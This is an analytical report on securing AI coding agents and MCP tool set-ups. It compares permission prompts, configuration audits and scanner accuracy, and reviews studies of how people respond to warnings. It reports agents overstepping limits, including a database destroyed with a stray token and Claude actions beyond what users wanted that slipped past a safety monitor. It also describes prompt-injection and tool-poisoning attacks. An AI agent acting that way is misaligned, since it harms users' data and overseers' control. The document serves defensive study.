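When Claude Code enters auto mode, it sets aside rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. According to Anthropic, these include rules that allow every shell command, interpreters such as Python, or scripts run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic calls its selection "best-effort" and says any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

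Claude Code does this in response to a configuration, and it works even if the user reads nothing. But it is temporary. Claude Code leaves the settings file unchanged and restores the rules when the user switches to another mode.

Suppose a developer allowed all Python commands in January, and the agent now tries to run a script that deletes a folder. In auto mode, the automated check reviews the script. If the developer presses Shift+Tab once, the session moves to Manual mode, which sounds more careful, but the January rule applies again and the script can run with neither a prompt nor a review. Recent versions also default to Manual mode when a script starts the agent, so an old rule can still apply when no one is present.

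Anthropic could delete such rules permanently, but that might break automated jobs that depend on them. It would be much less disruptive to show users a message naming the restored rules when they return to Manual mode. At present, users have to think to check for themselves with the `/permissions` command, which opens a dialog that Anthropic says lists every rule and the file it comes from.

Auto mode also has a prompt that falls between a setup warning and an approval prompt. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. One answer blocks such reads in all later sessions. The user can therefore make a lasting choice while considering a specific file, which is probably easier than judging the setting in the abstract.

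### An audit that the user has to run

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps. Its command `openclaw security audit` checks an existing configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, a user can add `--fix` to apply safe corrections, such as tighter file permissions, or `--deep` to also test the running system. The ordinary audit only reads settings and files and doesn't load the user's plugins.

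Some of the audit's checks consider several settings together. One group compares who can reach the agent with the "blast radius" of its tools, OpenClaw's term for how much damage they could do. An agent that only its owner can message may reasonably have a powerful tool that would be dangerous in an agent open to strangers. The audit also warns when several people's private messages to the agent share its main session, and OpenClaw recommends a more secure mode for handling them.

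These checks come closer to tracing a path than any of the labels or trust dialogs do, but they cover only part of the lethal trifecta. Untrusted text can come from someone who messages the agent, but it can also come from a web page or an email, even if only the owner talks to the agent.

The user has to run the audit, so someone who adds a dangerous tool may see no message at the time. Users can also suppress findings they have accepted. OpenClaw lets them limit a suppression to findings with particular wording, but a suppression that names only the type of check could also hide a later finding of that type about a different tool.

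### Consent rules, consent screens and token pages

The MCP specification leaves consent largely to the host, but it requires the host to show the command and get approval before a one-click installation. Older versions of VS Code show why that rule was needed. According to the blog den.dev, clicking "Install Server" for a local server ran its command immediately, so a malicious link could start a stranger's program. VS Code now shows the command first.

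But the command doesn't show what the key in the same configuration entry permits.

The service that grants access can provide some of this information. A user who reads Google's OAuth consent screen carefully can notice that a calendar tool is requesting permission to read all their email, but the screen can't show that the same agent also has a web tool. A page for creating tokens has the same limitation, and may be even less informative if it doesn't explain its options. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories, but they still have to decide which ones the task needs.

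Microsoft treats signing in to a service, trusting a server to start, and approving its tool calls as separate decisions in VS Code. A developer can make all three sensibly and still build a dangerous set-up, because none of them involves reviewing the connections already in place.

### What the messages leave out

The table compares the main messages and controls. Lockdown Mode and the treatment of broad rules act directly on the set-up, so they don't depend on a user heeding a warning.

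| Message or control | Trigger | What it considers | Whether it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Elevated Risk label | The user opens a labelled feature's settings | One feature | It stays on the screen until OpenAI removes it |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | A user or administrator turns it on | Features that reach outside services | It applies for as long as it is on |
| Claude Code's trust and server prompts | An unfamiliar folder, or servers in its `.mcp.json` | One folder and the servers it lists | Claude Code saves the answers |
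| Claude Code's bypass warning | First interactive session with checks off | The permission mode | Not normally, once the user accepts |
| Claude Code's treatment of broad rules | The session enters auto mode | All the user's saved permission rules | Each time the session enters auto mode |
| VS Code's project trust | An unfamiliar project | The project, including its servers | A server added later can start without a prompt |
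| VS Code's server trust | A server from outside the project first starts | One server | It can return when the configuration changes |
| OpenClaw's audit | The user runs a command | Many settings, some of them together | On each run, unless the user suppresses the finding |
| OAuth consent screen | An application requests access | One application's scopes | Usually when the application asks for more |

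None of these products' documented setup messages warns that a credential is broader than the task. Microsoft and Anthropic both advise people to limit access, but leave them to do it. The only automated check that compared access with a task was Anthropic's, which blocked the over-broad role in the billing case described earlier. It ran after setup, while the agent was working, so it had a request to compare with the role. A check during setup may have no task to compare, because somebody can paste a key into a configuration file before giving the agent any work.

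Warnings about combinations are almost as rare. OpenClaw's audit comes closest, by comparing who can reach the agent with what its tools can do. Anthropic's Agent SDK has a narrower check. It warns programmers who write a function to approve tool calls but also list a tool as already allowed, because that tool's calls then never reach the function. The check looks for conflicting settings, so it would not catch two tools that together let data escape.

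A VS Code user whose own profile includes both the file server and the search server from the first section may get a trust prompt when installing each one. Microsoft's description of the second prompt doesn't suggest that it changes if the agent can already read private files. When a user adds each server to Claude Code with `claude mcp add`, Claude Code confirms that it has saved the entry.

A host application could detect this combination more easily than an excessive credential. Its maker could reasonably object to a permanent warning label, because a coding agent with a terminal and web access often has all three parts of the trifecta from the start, so nearly everyone would see the label. That objection is weaker against a message that appears only when a new connection supplies the missing part. For example, the message could appear when a user adds a web tool to an agent that can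 already read private files and strangers' emails but has no way to send anything out.

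## What can an automated check find before an agent runs?

To warn users about a dangerous combination, a host application would need a program that can recognise the danger in a set-up. A configuration audit does this by checking an agent's tools, permissions and credentials, either before the agent starts or at intervals afterwards. *MCP Safety Audit* (2025) describes a scanner that takes Claude Desktop's configuration file and returns a security report in less than a minute. Newer programs check more, but researchers have mostly tested them on deliberately planted faults. Those tests show what a program can find but give little indication of how often it would flag a harmless set-up.

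### Agent Audit, step by step

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source program that a developer runs on a project before deploying an agent. The program runs four scanners in parallel.

One scanner parses MCP configuration files in nine formats, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Its rules flag overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, sensitive values in `env`, missing authentication or sandboxing, and an excessive number of servers. It would probably flag the search key and the lack of a sandbox in the first section's example configuration. None of the configuration rules in the paper checks for the lethal trifecta. The rule about the number of servers comes closest, but two servers were enough to create the trifecta in that example.

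Another scanner reads the Python code of the agent's tools. It traces values that an outsider could influence, such as a tool's inputs or the model's output, and reports a fault if one reaches a dangerous function such as `eval()`, which runs text as code. A calculator tool that passes its input to `eval()` does sums correctly, but it would also run any program that an attacker tricked the agent into entering, for example through an email. The scanner does not follow a value from one function into another, so it can miss faults that span several functions.

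The credential scanner compares text with more than 40 patterns for keys and passwords, then uses Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness, to discard placeholders. The privilege scanner looks for signs that the agent has too much power over the machine, such as access to the system's credential store or administrator commands that need no password.

Agent Audit then gives each finding a confidence score and sorts it:

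| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | Block |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | Warn |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Inform |
| Below 0.30 | Suppress |

A finding inside a function that the agent can call starts with a score of 0.90, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the code cleans the input before using it, the program multiplies the score by 0.20. A warning at 0.90 would then fall to 0.18, and the developer would not see it. The team set the thresholds by experiment, so a score of 0.92 doesn't mean a 92% chance of a real fault.

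In a test on 22 samples with 42 known faults, Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, so 87% of its reports were correct. All 6 false alarms came from the rules for MCP configurations, which also found all 10 configuration faults. Only 10 of the 16 reports from those rules (about 63%) were correct.

Zhang and colleagues built both the program and the benchmark, so they knew which kinds of fault the benchmark would contain. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of its 42 faults, but neither can interpret MCP configurations. The paper also lists 11 faults found and 26 missed for Bandit, which leaves five unaccounted for. It gives Bandit's detection rate as 29.7%, which is 11 out of 37, but the rate out of 42 would be 26.2%.

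### Reading code and running it

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for powerful abilities, such as running commands or writing files, whether or not the code contains a mistake. Unlike Agent Audit, which never runs the tools it checks, mcp-sec-audit can also start a server in an isolated container, send hostile test inputs to its tools, and record the files, programs and network connections the server uses.

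The team tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The text rules detected both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which the rules don't yet support. The method that runs the servers detected all nine.

That perfect score is weak evidence because the test included no harmless servers. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although one had malicious tools and another only had outdated packages. The monitor may have been recording something that most JavaScript servers do in that container. Running a harmless JavaScript server there would have helped test this explanation.

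On a separate benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, the text rules detected 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. The program rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk and the rest as medium, so a developer who acted only on high-risk ratings would have ignored all of them.

MCP Pitfall Lab tests whole agents as well as servers. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, attack agents that handle email, documents and cryptocurrency, and record every tool call. They define six common developer mistakes. A program can look for four of them without running anything:

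- a tool description that contains instructions about where to send things
- a recipient or address field that accepts any value
- no check by the server on risky values
- no log of risky actions

The other two mistakes involve how data moves, for example when an agent takes text from one tool and sends it out through another. A static check, which only reads code and definitions, can show that such a route exists, but confirming that data took it requires a record of a run.

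The static check looked for each of the four visible mistakes in six servers, for a total of 24 cases. It found all 12 mistakes that were present, but also flagged 9 of the 12 cases with no mistake.

Hao and Tan also repaired their servers, which reduced the findings from a separate code check from 29 to none. Attacks on the email agent then stopped succeeding. The success rate against the cryptocurrency agent fell from 75% to 50%, so half of the attacks still worked even though the check found nothing more in its server. Against the document agent, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, but the team lists only 36 runs for each agent, so the rise could be chance. The tests used GPT-4.1-mini, an old model by 2026 standards, and a newer one would probably resist more of the attacks.

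Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that no single method suits every part of an agent. Fixed rules are best for recognising software with a known flaw. Finding unknown flaws in a server's code requires a tool that can interpret it, and some weaknesses in an agent's behaviour appear only when someone interacts with the agent. The team works at Tencent, whose open-source scanner combines all three methods. A check made on connection can use the first two, but can provide only a guess about how the agent will behave later.

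### Flagged servers and confirmed faults

Surveys that use these methods can make the problem look larger than anyone has shown it to be. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran code scanners on 222 Python server projects, and the scanners reported at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). An outsider can't necessarily exploit a reported weakness.

The file-access study by Huang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is more careful because it separates an initial screen of many servers from a three-run sandbox test. The sandbox test showed whether selected tools could expose files outside their intended limits.

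| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued | 21,097 | Servers in nine registries |
| Suitable for a local test | 7,222 | Open-source servers |
| Triaged | 4,806 | Servers that started and listed their tools |
| Flagged by a coarse screen | 787 | Servers that can use files although their category is not file handling |
| Confirmed by the three runs | 150 | Tools, each with one set of intended limits |

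The 787 flagged servers are 16.4% of those triaged, but a flag does not establish that a server has a fault. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory may legitimately use files to store it. Huang and colleagues describe the screen as coarse and had no independent data to measure its accuracy. A separate scan of the code flagged 2,818 servers, but those flags are also only suspicions.

The 150 faulty tools can include several from one server, and the team tested only selected candidates that it could run. Dividing 150 by 787 therefore would not give the share of flags that were right, and the catalogue probably contains more than 150 faulty tools.

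The three runs behind a "confirmed" result prove that a tool returned a secret from outside its intended area, but the team had to estimate that area and did not measure how accurate its estimates were. The test would count a legitimate file access as a fault if the estimate was too strict, and miss a real fault if it was too generous.

The team reported 13 findings to developers. Two were in Anthropic's own Git server, and both now have fixes.

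### An imagined audit of the ticket-reading agent

The Supabase demonstration is a good test of what an audit could contribute, because we know the path from the attacker's ticket to the private tables. Suppose the developer runs an audit just after connecting the database. Some details in this example are invented, including the missing version number and the location of the backups.

| Finding | Where the information is | Fix |
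|---|---|---|
| The entry names no version of the server | Configuration file | Name a version, and check again before updating |
| The key is in plain text | Configuration file | Keep the key in a secure store |
| The server runs without a sandbox | Host application | Use a sandbox that can reach only the database |
| The key can read every table | Database provider | Issue a key for the tickets table only |
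| The key never expires | Database provider | Issue a short-lived key |
| The key can delete the tables, and the backups are in the same account | Database provider | Remove the delete permission, and keep a copy elsewhere |
| Customers write the tickets and read the replies | Someone who knows the support system | Have staff release each reply |

A program could produce the first three findings almost instantly from information on the developer's machine. But fixing all three would not have stopped the attack, because the stolen tokens travelled through the database connection that the developer had deliberately set up. Fixing the fourth would have stopped it, but to make that finding the audit needs to know the key's role, which only the provider can reliably report.

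The last finding requires information from a person, because the configuration doesn't show that strangers write to one of the tables, and the database may not either. The audit could include the question "Can anyone outside your organisation add text to this database?" Most developers could answer that in a few seconds, whereas "Is this configuration safe?" would require them to do the whole analysis themselves. A program could then use the answer to apply the path test and report the complete route.

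### What a setup check could cover

The imagined audit suggests six subjects for a check at setup:

- the server's origin and version
- the files and networks it can reach
- what each credential permits and when it expires
- combinations of tools that complete a path for theft
- a missing sandbox
- whether the owner could recover from a deletion

The host can check a server's origin, version and sandbox, because it launches local servers itself and package registries publish the rest. Finding out what a server can reach is harder. Without a sandbox, a local server can reach everything the user can, so an accurate warning would be nearly identical for every server. Huang and colleagues propose that each tool declare the files it needs in the list it sends to the host. The host could show this declaration to the user before approval and then enforce it with a sandbox. A dishonest developer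 could still ask for too much, but the user would see the request, and the sandbox would limit each tool to the files it declared.

An automated check of a credential depends on whether the issuer lets the host look up the key's scope, as shown in the earlier table of who can see what. If it doesn't, the host could at least report that the scope is unknown. That would have been accurate for the Railway token used to destroy PocketOS's database.

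To find risky combinations of tools, a check needs to know which tools bring in data from outside, and it can often predict this from their descriptions alone. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a program that does so. Reviewers with access to the source code agreed with its predictions for 93.7% of the tools. The study also found that 132 of 143 tools passed on outside text without filtering it, so a check could reasonably assume that instructions in the text will reach the model.

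Some scanners already look for dangerous combinations. One, mcp-scan, searches for "toxic flows", and Tencent's tool tries to recognise attacks that involve several tools. But *MCP-38* (2026) checked five security tools, including these two, against a list of 38 kinds of threat and found that together they covered at most 18.

Recovery is the most neglected subject. The papers on Agent Audit, mcp-sec-audit and MCP Pitfall Lab do not mention backups. A host can't easily test a backup, but it could ask for the date of the last successful restore whenever a user adds a credential that can delete data. At PocketOS, someone answering that question honestly would have discovered that the newest separate copy was three months old.

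### How many of the alarms would be right?

A check can catch nearly every dangerous set-up and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 set-ups are dangerous, and that a check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises

0.95 × 50 = 47.5 correct alarms and 0.10 × 950 = 95 false ones.

The share of alarms that are right is

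47.5 / (47.5 + 95) ≈ 0.33,

or one in three. If only 10 of the 1,000 set-ups were dangerous, the share would fall to about 9%. For nine alarms in ten to be right in the original example, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of the harmless set-ups.

Agent Audit's 87% would probably be lower in ordinary use. Its benchmark averages almost two faults per sample, and most real projects presumably have fewer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the reports.

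Some scanners do much worse than the invented one. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 sessions. The scanner caught 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the others, so an alarm was no evidence of tampering. The test used only the scanner's text patterns, not the language model it can also use to judge tools.

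According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), the language model judges tools by their descriptions and labels some of them unsafe simply because they are powerful. A terminal tool, for example, is meant to run commands, so a programmer learns nothing new from a warning that it is dangerous. VIPER-MCP avoids this by tracing a suspected fault through the code and then trying to trigger it. It raised no false alarms in tests on harmless servers, but it missed kinds of fault that its developers had not yet included.

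Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem, because a registry still has to decide how many must flag an add-on before it is blocked. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 add-ons for OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%).

The scanners' results differ partly because they are designed to detect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a similar study, found that VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 72.8% of the add-ons that the registry judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of those add-ons, but 75.3% of those judged merely suspicious. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that any scanner is bad at detecting what it was designed to detect.

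An audit can avoid many false alarms by reporting facts instead of predicting attacks. Whether a key can delete a database and whether a sandbox is on both have definite answers. The developer may have a good reason for either setting and find the report unwelcome, but it would still be correct. Blocking a connection is easier to justify with facts like these than with a guess about whether the server is malicious.

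### Tools that change after approval

A check at setup covers only the configuration on that day. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that a user has approved. Its provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the same name and version number. MCP clients at the time did not usually compare a tool's current definition with the one the user had approved, so the client would not have asked the user to approve the change.

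VS Code can now ask again when a server's configuration changes, but that wouldn't help here because the user's configuration wouldn't change. Users of postmark-mcp who had not pinned a version likewise received the malicious update without any change to the entry that named the package.

Such changes are common enough to need a routine. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. For a user with ten servers that change independently at this rate, the chance of at least one changed entry within a month is

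1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

Most of these changes are presumably ordinary updates, so a host that warned about every one would mostly interrupt people unnecessarily. It could instead rerun its audit silently and warn them only if the result got worse.

Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its description changes, and periodically checking the whole catalogue. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and editing even one letter changes it. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most would catch just 10% or so of the new descriptions, because about half of those descriptions belong to newly added servers. Checking every change is manageable, at about 39 changed descriptions a day across the registry.

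These figures cover only the short descriptions in the registry. A server's code and the definitions it sends to the model while running can both change while the registry entry stays the same.

Pinning a tool's version and checking the hash of its definition can also miss changes in its behavior. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different answers although their version numbers had not changed. This was not necessarily tampering, since a tool may depend on an outside service or on other packages that change independently.

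ProbeID is designed to detect such changes. When the owner first approves a tool, ProbeID stores the tool's answers to a set of test requests. Later it secretly picks some of those requests, repeats them and compares the new answers with the stored ones. The method depends on the tool being trustworthy at the start, and it can't detect theft that leaves the answers unchanged. It would have missed postmark-mcp if the server added the hidden recipient but still reported each email as sent in the usual way.

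### Code that does not match its description

A tool's code can also differ from its description when the tool is first released. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the two in 19,200 tools. The model found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools and at least one mismatch in 35% of the 2,214 servers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a weather tool also records the cities the user asks about and sends them to an analytics service.

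Only about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools, were undisclosed side effects like this one. The most common mismatch was a tool described as doing more than it could. That might make an agent choose the wrong tool, but it gives the tool no hidden power.

The overall figure is probably a little low. The team manually checked 200 tools that the model had passed and found a mismatch in five. At that rate, the model would have missed nearly 380 mismatches among all the tools it passed, and the true rate would be about 13% of the tools with usable descriptions, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

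The existing security scanners Agent Scan and MCP-Shield flagged 50 and 21 of the 197 mismatches that the team verified, while the team's own program flagged 192. The comparison favours that program, because it had selected most of the 197. Even so, scanners that read only descriptions can't be expected to catch many mismatches. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers and tested mcp-scan on them. It detected four, all of which had malicious text in a tool's description.

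An automated check can read the code of a local server, but usually not that of a remote server, whose operator can also replace the code at any time. If a language model does the reading, the code or description may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their scanner to treat everything it reads as untrusted.

### Credentials and settings outside the check

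The token used to destroy PocketOS's database was in an unrelated file, so no check of the connected tools would have found it. To find such a token, an audit would have to search every file the agent can read, including notes and documentation. Agent Audit missed two faults in its own benchmark, and one of them was a credential in a document.

On a typical laptop, that search would cover much of the owner's personal data and turn up many old keys of unknown scope. If a sandbox limits the agent to one project folder, the audit has to search only that folder, because the agent can't reach keys stored elsewhere.

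An agent that can edit its own settings or the instruction files it reads at startup can also undo an approved set-up. Huang and colleagues found a related flaw in the Memory MCP server, which saves information between sessions. An attacker who controlled where the server stored its data could cause an ordinary save to alter a configuration file. The developers have since fixed the flaw. More generally, the host can keep settings where the agent can't write, so only the user can change them.

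### What repeated audits and runtime limits add

A repeated audit catches changes made after setup, and it can use knowledge that did not exist at setup. For example, a weekly scan against the public database that listed postmark-mcp as malicious would have found the package, on average, three or four days after the listing.

But repeating an audit with the same rules on an unchanged set-up gives the same result. If the rules can't recognise a fault, running the audit a hundred times won't find it, and the clean reports may give the owner false confidence.

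Runtime limits apply while the agent works, and they don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. A sandbox can block a connection to an unknown address whether a malicious package, a stranger's instruction or the agent's own mistake caused it. But somebody has to decide what to allow, and a limit that is too tight stops legitimate work. Monitoring can also record what the agent did, which helps investigate a theft but does not recover the data. Hao and Tan needed such a record to establish that data had moved from one tool to another.

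## Do warnings change what people do?

Even an accurate audit can't prevent an incident if people ignore its result. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 on how well people read Claude Code's approval prompts, most participants missed an obvious danger. But approval prompts appear often and in the middle of work, so the experiment doesn't directly show how people would respond to a warning during setup. Older studies of browsers, phones and programming tools fill part of that gap.

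### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

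Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both, with people reviewing what the check allowed, would have raised the total in this experiment only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%.

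Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most likely reason. But each tester saw only one altered prompt, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. In one laboratory study described by Akhawe and Felt, whose paper is discussed below, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. A developer with a live database at stake would probably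 refuse more often than these testers did, but it is unknown whether the difference would be large enough to matter, given the gap between 14% and 89%.

The check's 89% also has to be read alongside how often it blocks harmless actions, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

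Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of these actions in their own work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice can be consistent with the experiment if these reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

### What people approve at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate is weak evidence of it, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

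The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they read some of what the agent shows them. This doesn't show that they would read permission prompts if there were fewer, because plans and prompts differ not only in how often they appear. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and a user may reject it just to ask for a different design, while rejecting a single command is mostly useful when the command is wrong.

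Anthropic also compared the two modes using the real sessions described earlier, which its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This wasn't an experiment either, since users chose their own mode. Developers who prefer manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm even if the prompts helped.

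The flagging itself could also create a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and that the safety system flagged all six in both. If it flagged 100 manual sessions in total but 250 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be

6 / 100 = 6% and 6 / 250 = 2.4%,

although the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, readers would need to know how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, and out of how many. Anthropic's controlled study is therefore much better evidence than its field data that people miss dangerous commands.

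### Would a rarer warning do better?

Someone who sees dozens of approval prompts in a day may add a new tool only once a month. Users would therefore tire less of a setup warning, and they would see it while thinking about the connection. Android phones once had a very similar warning. When a user pressed "Download", a final page listed everything the app would be able to do, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

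Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that few people used the permissions page. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The team also watched 24 people install an app in person. Four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew about them, and ten had never noticed that the page listed any.

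Comprehension was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. On average, those who said they had looked at permissions answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. Multiplying the two rates gives

0.175 × 0.303 ≈ 5%,

a rough estimate of how often a user both looked and fully understood a given permission. The scoring was strict, since a respondent had to select every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right.

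Some of the mistakes came from the wording. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and respondents were almost as likely to think it let the app charge their credit card (32%) as place calls (35%). Respondents understood "Full Internet access" little better. Only 41% recognised that it let an app send information to its maker's server, the ability that completes the lethal trifecta.

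Making a warning rare isn't enough. The Android page appeared much less often than an approval prompt does, but about 90% of apps triggered it, so users could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular app was unusual. Of the ten participants who knew about permissions but didn't look at them, three said they used to look. If a host application showed the same caution for every MCP server, its users would probably stop looking too, even if they seldom added a server.

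The warnings had some effect, as five of the 25 people interviewed could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles, so a careful minority may protect others by writing about what they notice. That works for a popular app with thousands of reviews, but not for one company's private combination of tools and keys.

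### Why people heed some browser warnings

Browser warnings have a better record. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Warnings about malware, phishing and certificates all covered the whole page. Phishing sites imitate others to steal passwords, and certificate warnings appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

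| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Laboratory studies of an older but similar Firefox certificate warning had recorded click-through rates of 55% to 80%, well above the 33% that Akhawe and Felt found. The wording had changed between the studies, but they attribute part of the gap to the laboratory setting, which is another reason to expect developers at work to do better than Anthropic's testers.

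People ignored Chrome's certificate warning far more often than its malware warning. The certificate warning appeared only somewhat more often, with copies of Chrome that displayed each kind at least once averaging 3.7 certificate warnings and 2.8 malware warnings over about five weeks. The warnings differed much more in how often they were right. The list behind the malware warnings had a negligible false alarm rate, while many certificate warnings came from harmless errors, such as an administrator forgetting to renew a certificate. People who have learned that a warning is usually wrong have some reason to ignore it. False alarms from configuration scanners could therefore reduce a setup warning's effect more than its frequency would.

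The text of a warning also seems to matter. Chrome's certificate warning explained the particular error, and people clicked through 81.8% of the warnings about an unrecognised issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They also dismissed the issuer warning, which was more common, more quickly, which is consistent with fatigue. In Firefox, which explained the error only in a later dialog, the type of error made little difference. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so almost nobody would learn what a key can do from a setup dialog that put this information behind a similar link.

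Making a browser warning harder to dismiss had less effect than its designers expected. Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to. They didn't design the study to test this, and the two browsers' users may differ in other ways. Still, adding an extra "I understand the risks" button to a host probably won't have much effect.

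Technical skill may reduce caution. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so it isn't a general rule. But the developers who connect agents to databases may be less likely than the public to heed warnings.

Trust in a familiar name can also lead people to ignore a warning. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt think this happened because Chrome warned about an entire site when only one part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a malicious source, and people who knew the site didn't believe the warning. A developer might react the same way to a warning about Sentry, a reputable service that returns text written by strangers.

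The comparison with browsers has a serious weakness. Someone who heeds a malware warning usually loses one web page and can look for another, but people have much more to give up when a setup warning only advises them to stop, because they may lose the tool they had just decided to install.

### Advice that includes a fix

A warning is easier to follow if it shows people another way to finish the job. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tested such a warning on 53 Python programmers. The participants used PyCrypto, a widely used encryption library, to write code that encrypted text and created and stored a key. The team randomly gave some of them a modified version of the library that printed a warning whenever their code used certain weak methods. The warning identified the line at fault, described the risk, and included secure replacement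 code and instructions for turning the warning off.

Participants who saw the warning usually acted on it:

| | Became secure | Stayed insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 8 | 3 |
| Similar code, no warning | 1 | 21 |

The odds of a fix were 56 times as high with the warning (8/3 versus 1/21). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but 11 warned cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The observed rate was 73%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

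Only three of the eight fixes used the suggested code unchanged. In the other five, the programmers adapted it or chose a different secure method. The example was therefore useful even to people who didn't copy it, though two of them seem to have chosen differently because they had trouble getting it to run.

This warning had several advantages that a setup warning might lack. It was never a false alarm, because the methods it covered are weak wherever they appear. The replacement did the same job as the original. The participants were unpaid volunteers, so they were probably more interested than most, and the instructions asked them to imagine users in dangerous places whose devices might be hacked. They also saw the warning only once or twice, so we can't tell from the study whether they would still have read it after a month.

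The warning appeared for only 11 of the 22 insecure solutions that the group with the modified library wrote. The 8 fixes therefore covered about 36% of that group's insecure solutions, although the warning usually worked when it appeared.

A host application could offer a comparable fix for some connections. If a developer pastes in a database key with full control, the host could link to the provider's page for creating a read-only one. Offering a replacement for a combination of tools is harder, because the developer may need all of them for the same task.

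### Telling people about a fault they already have

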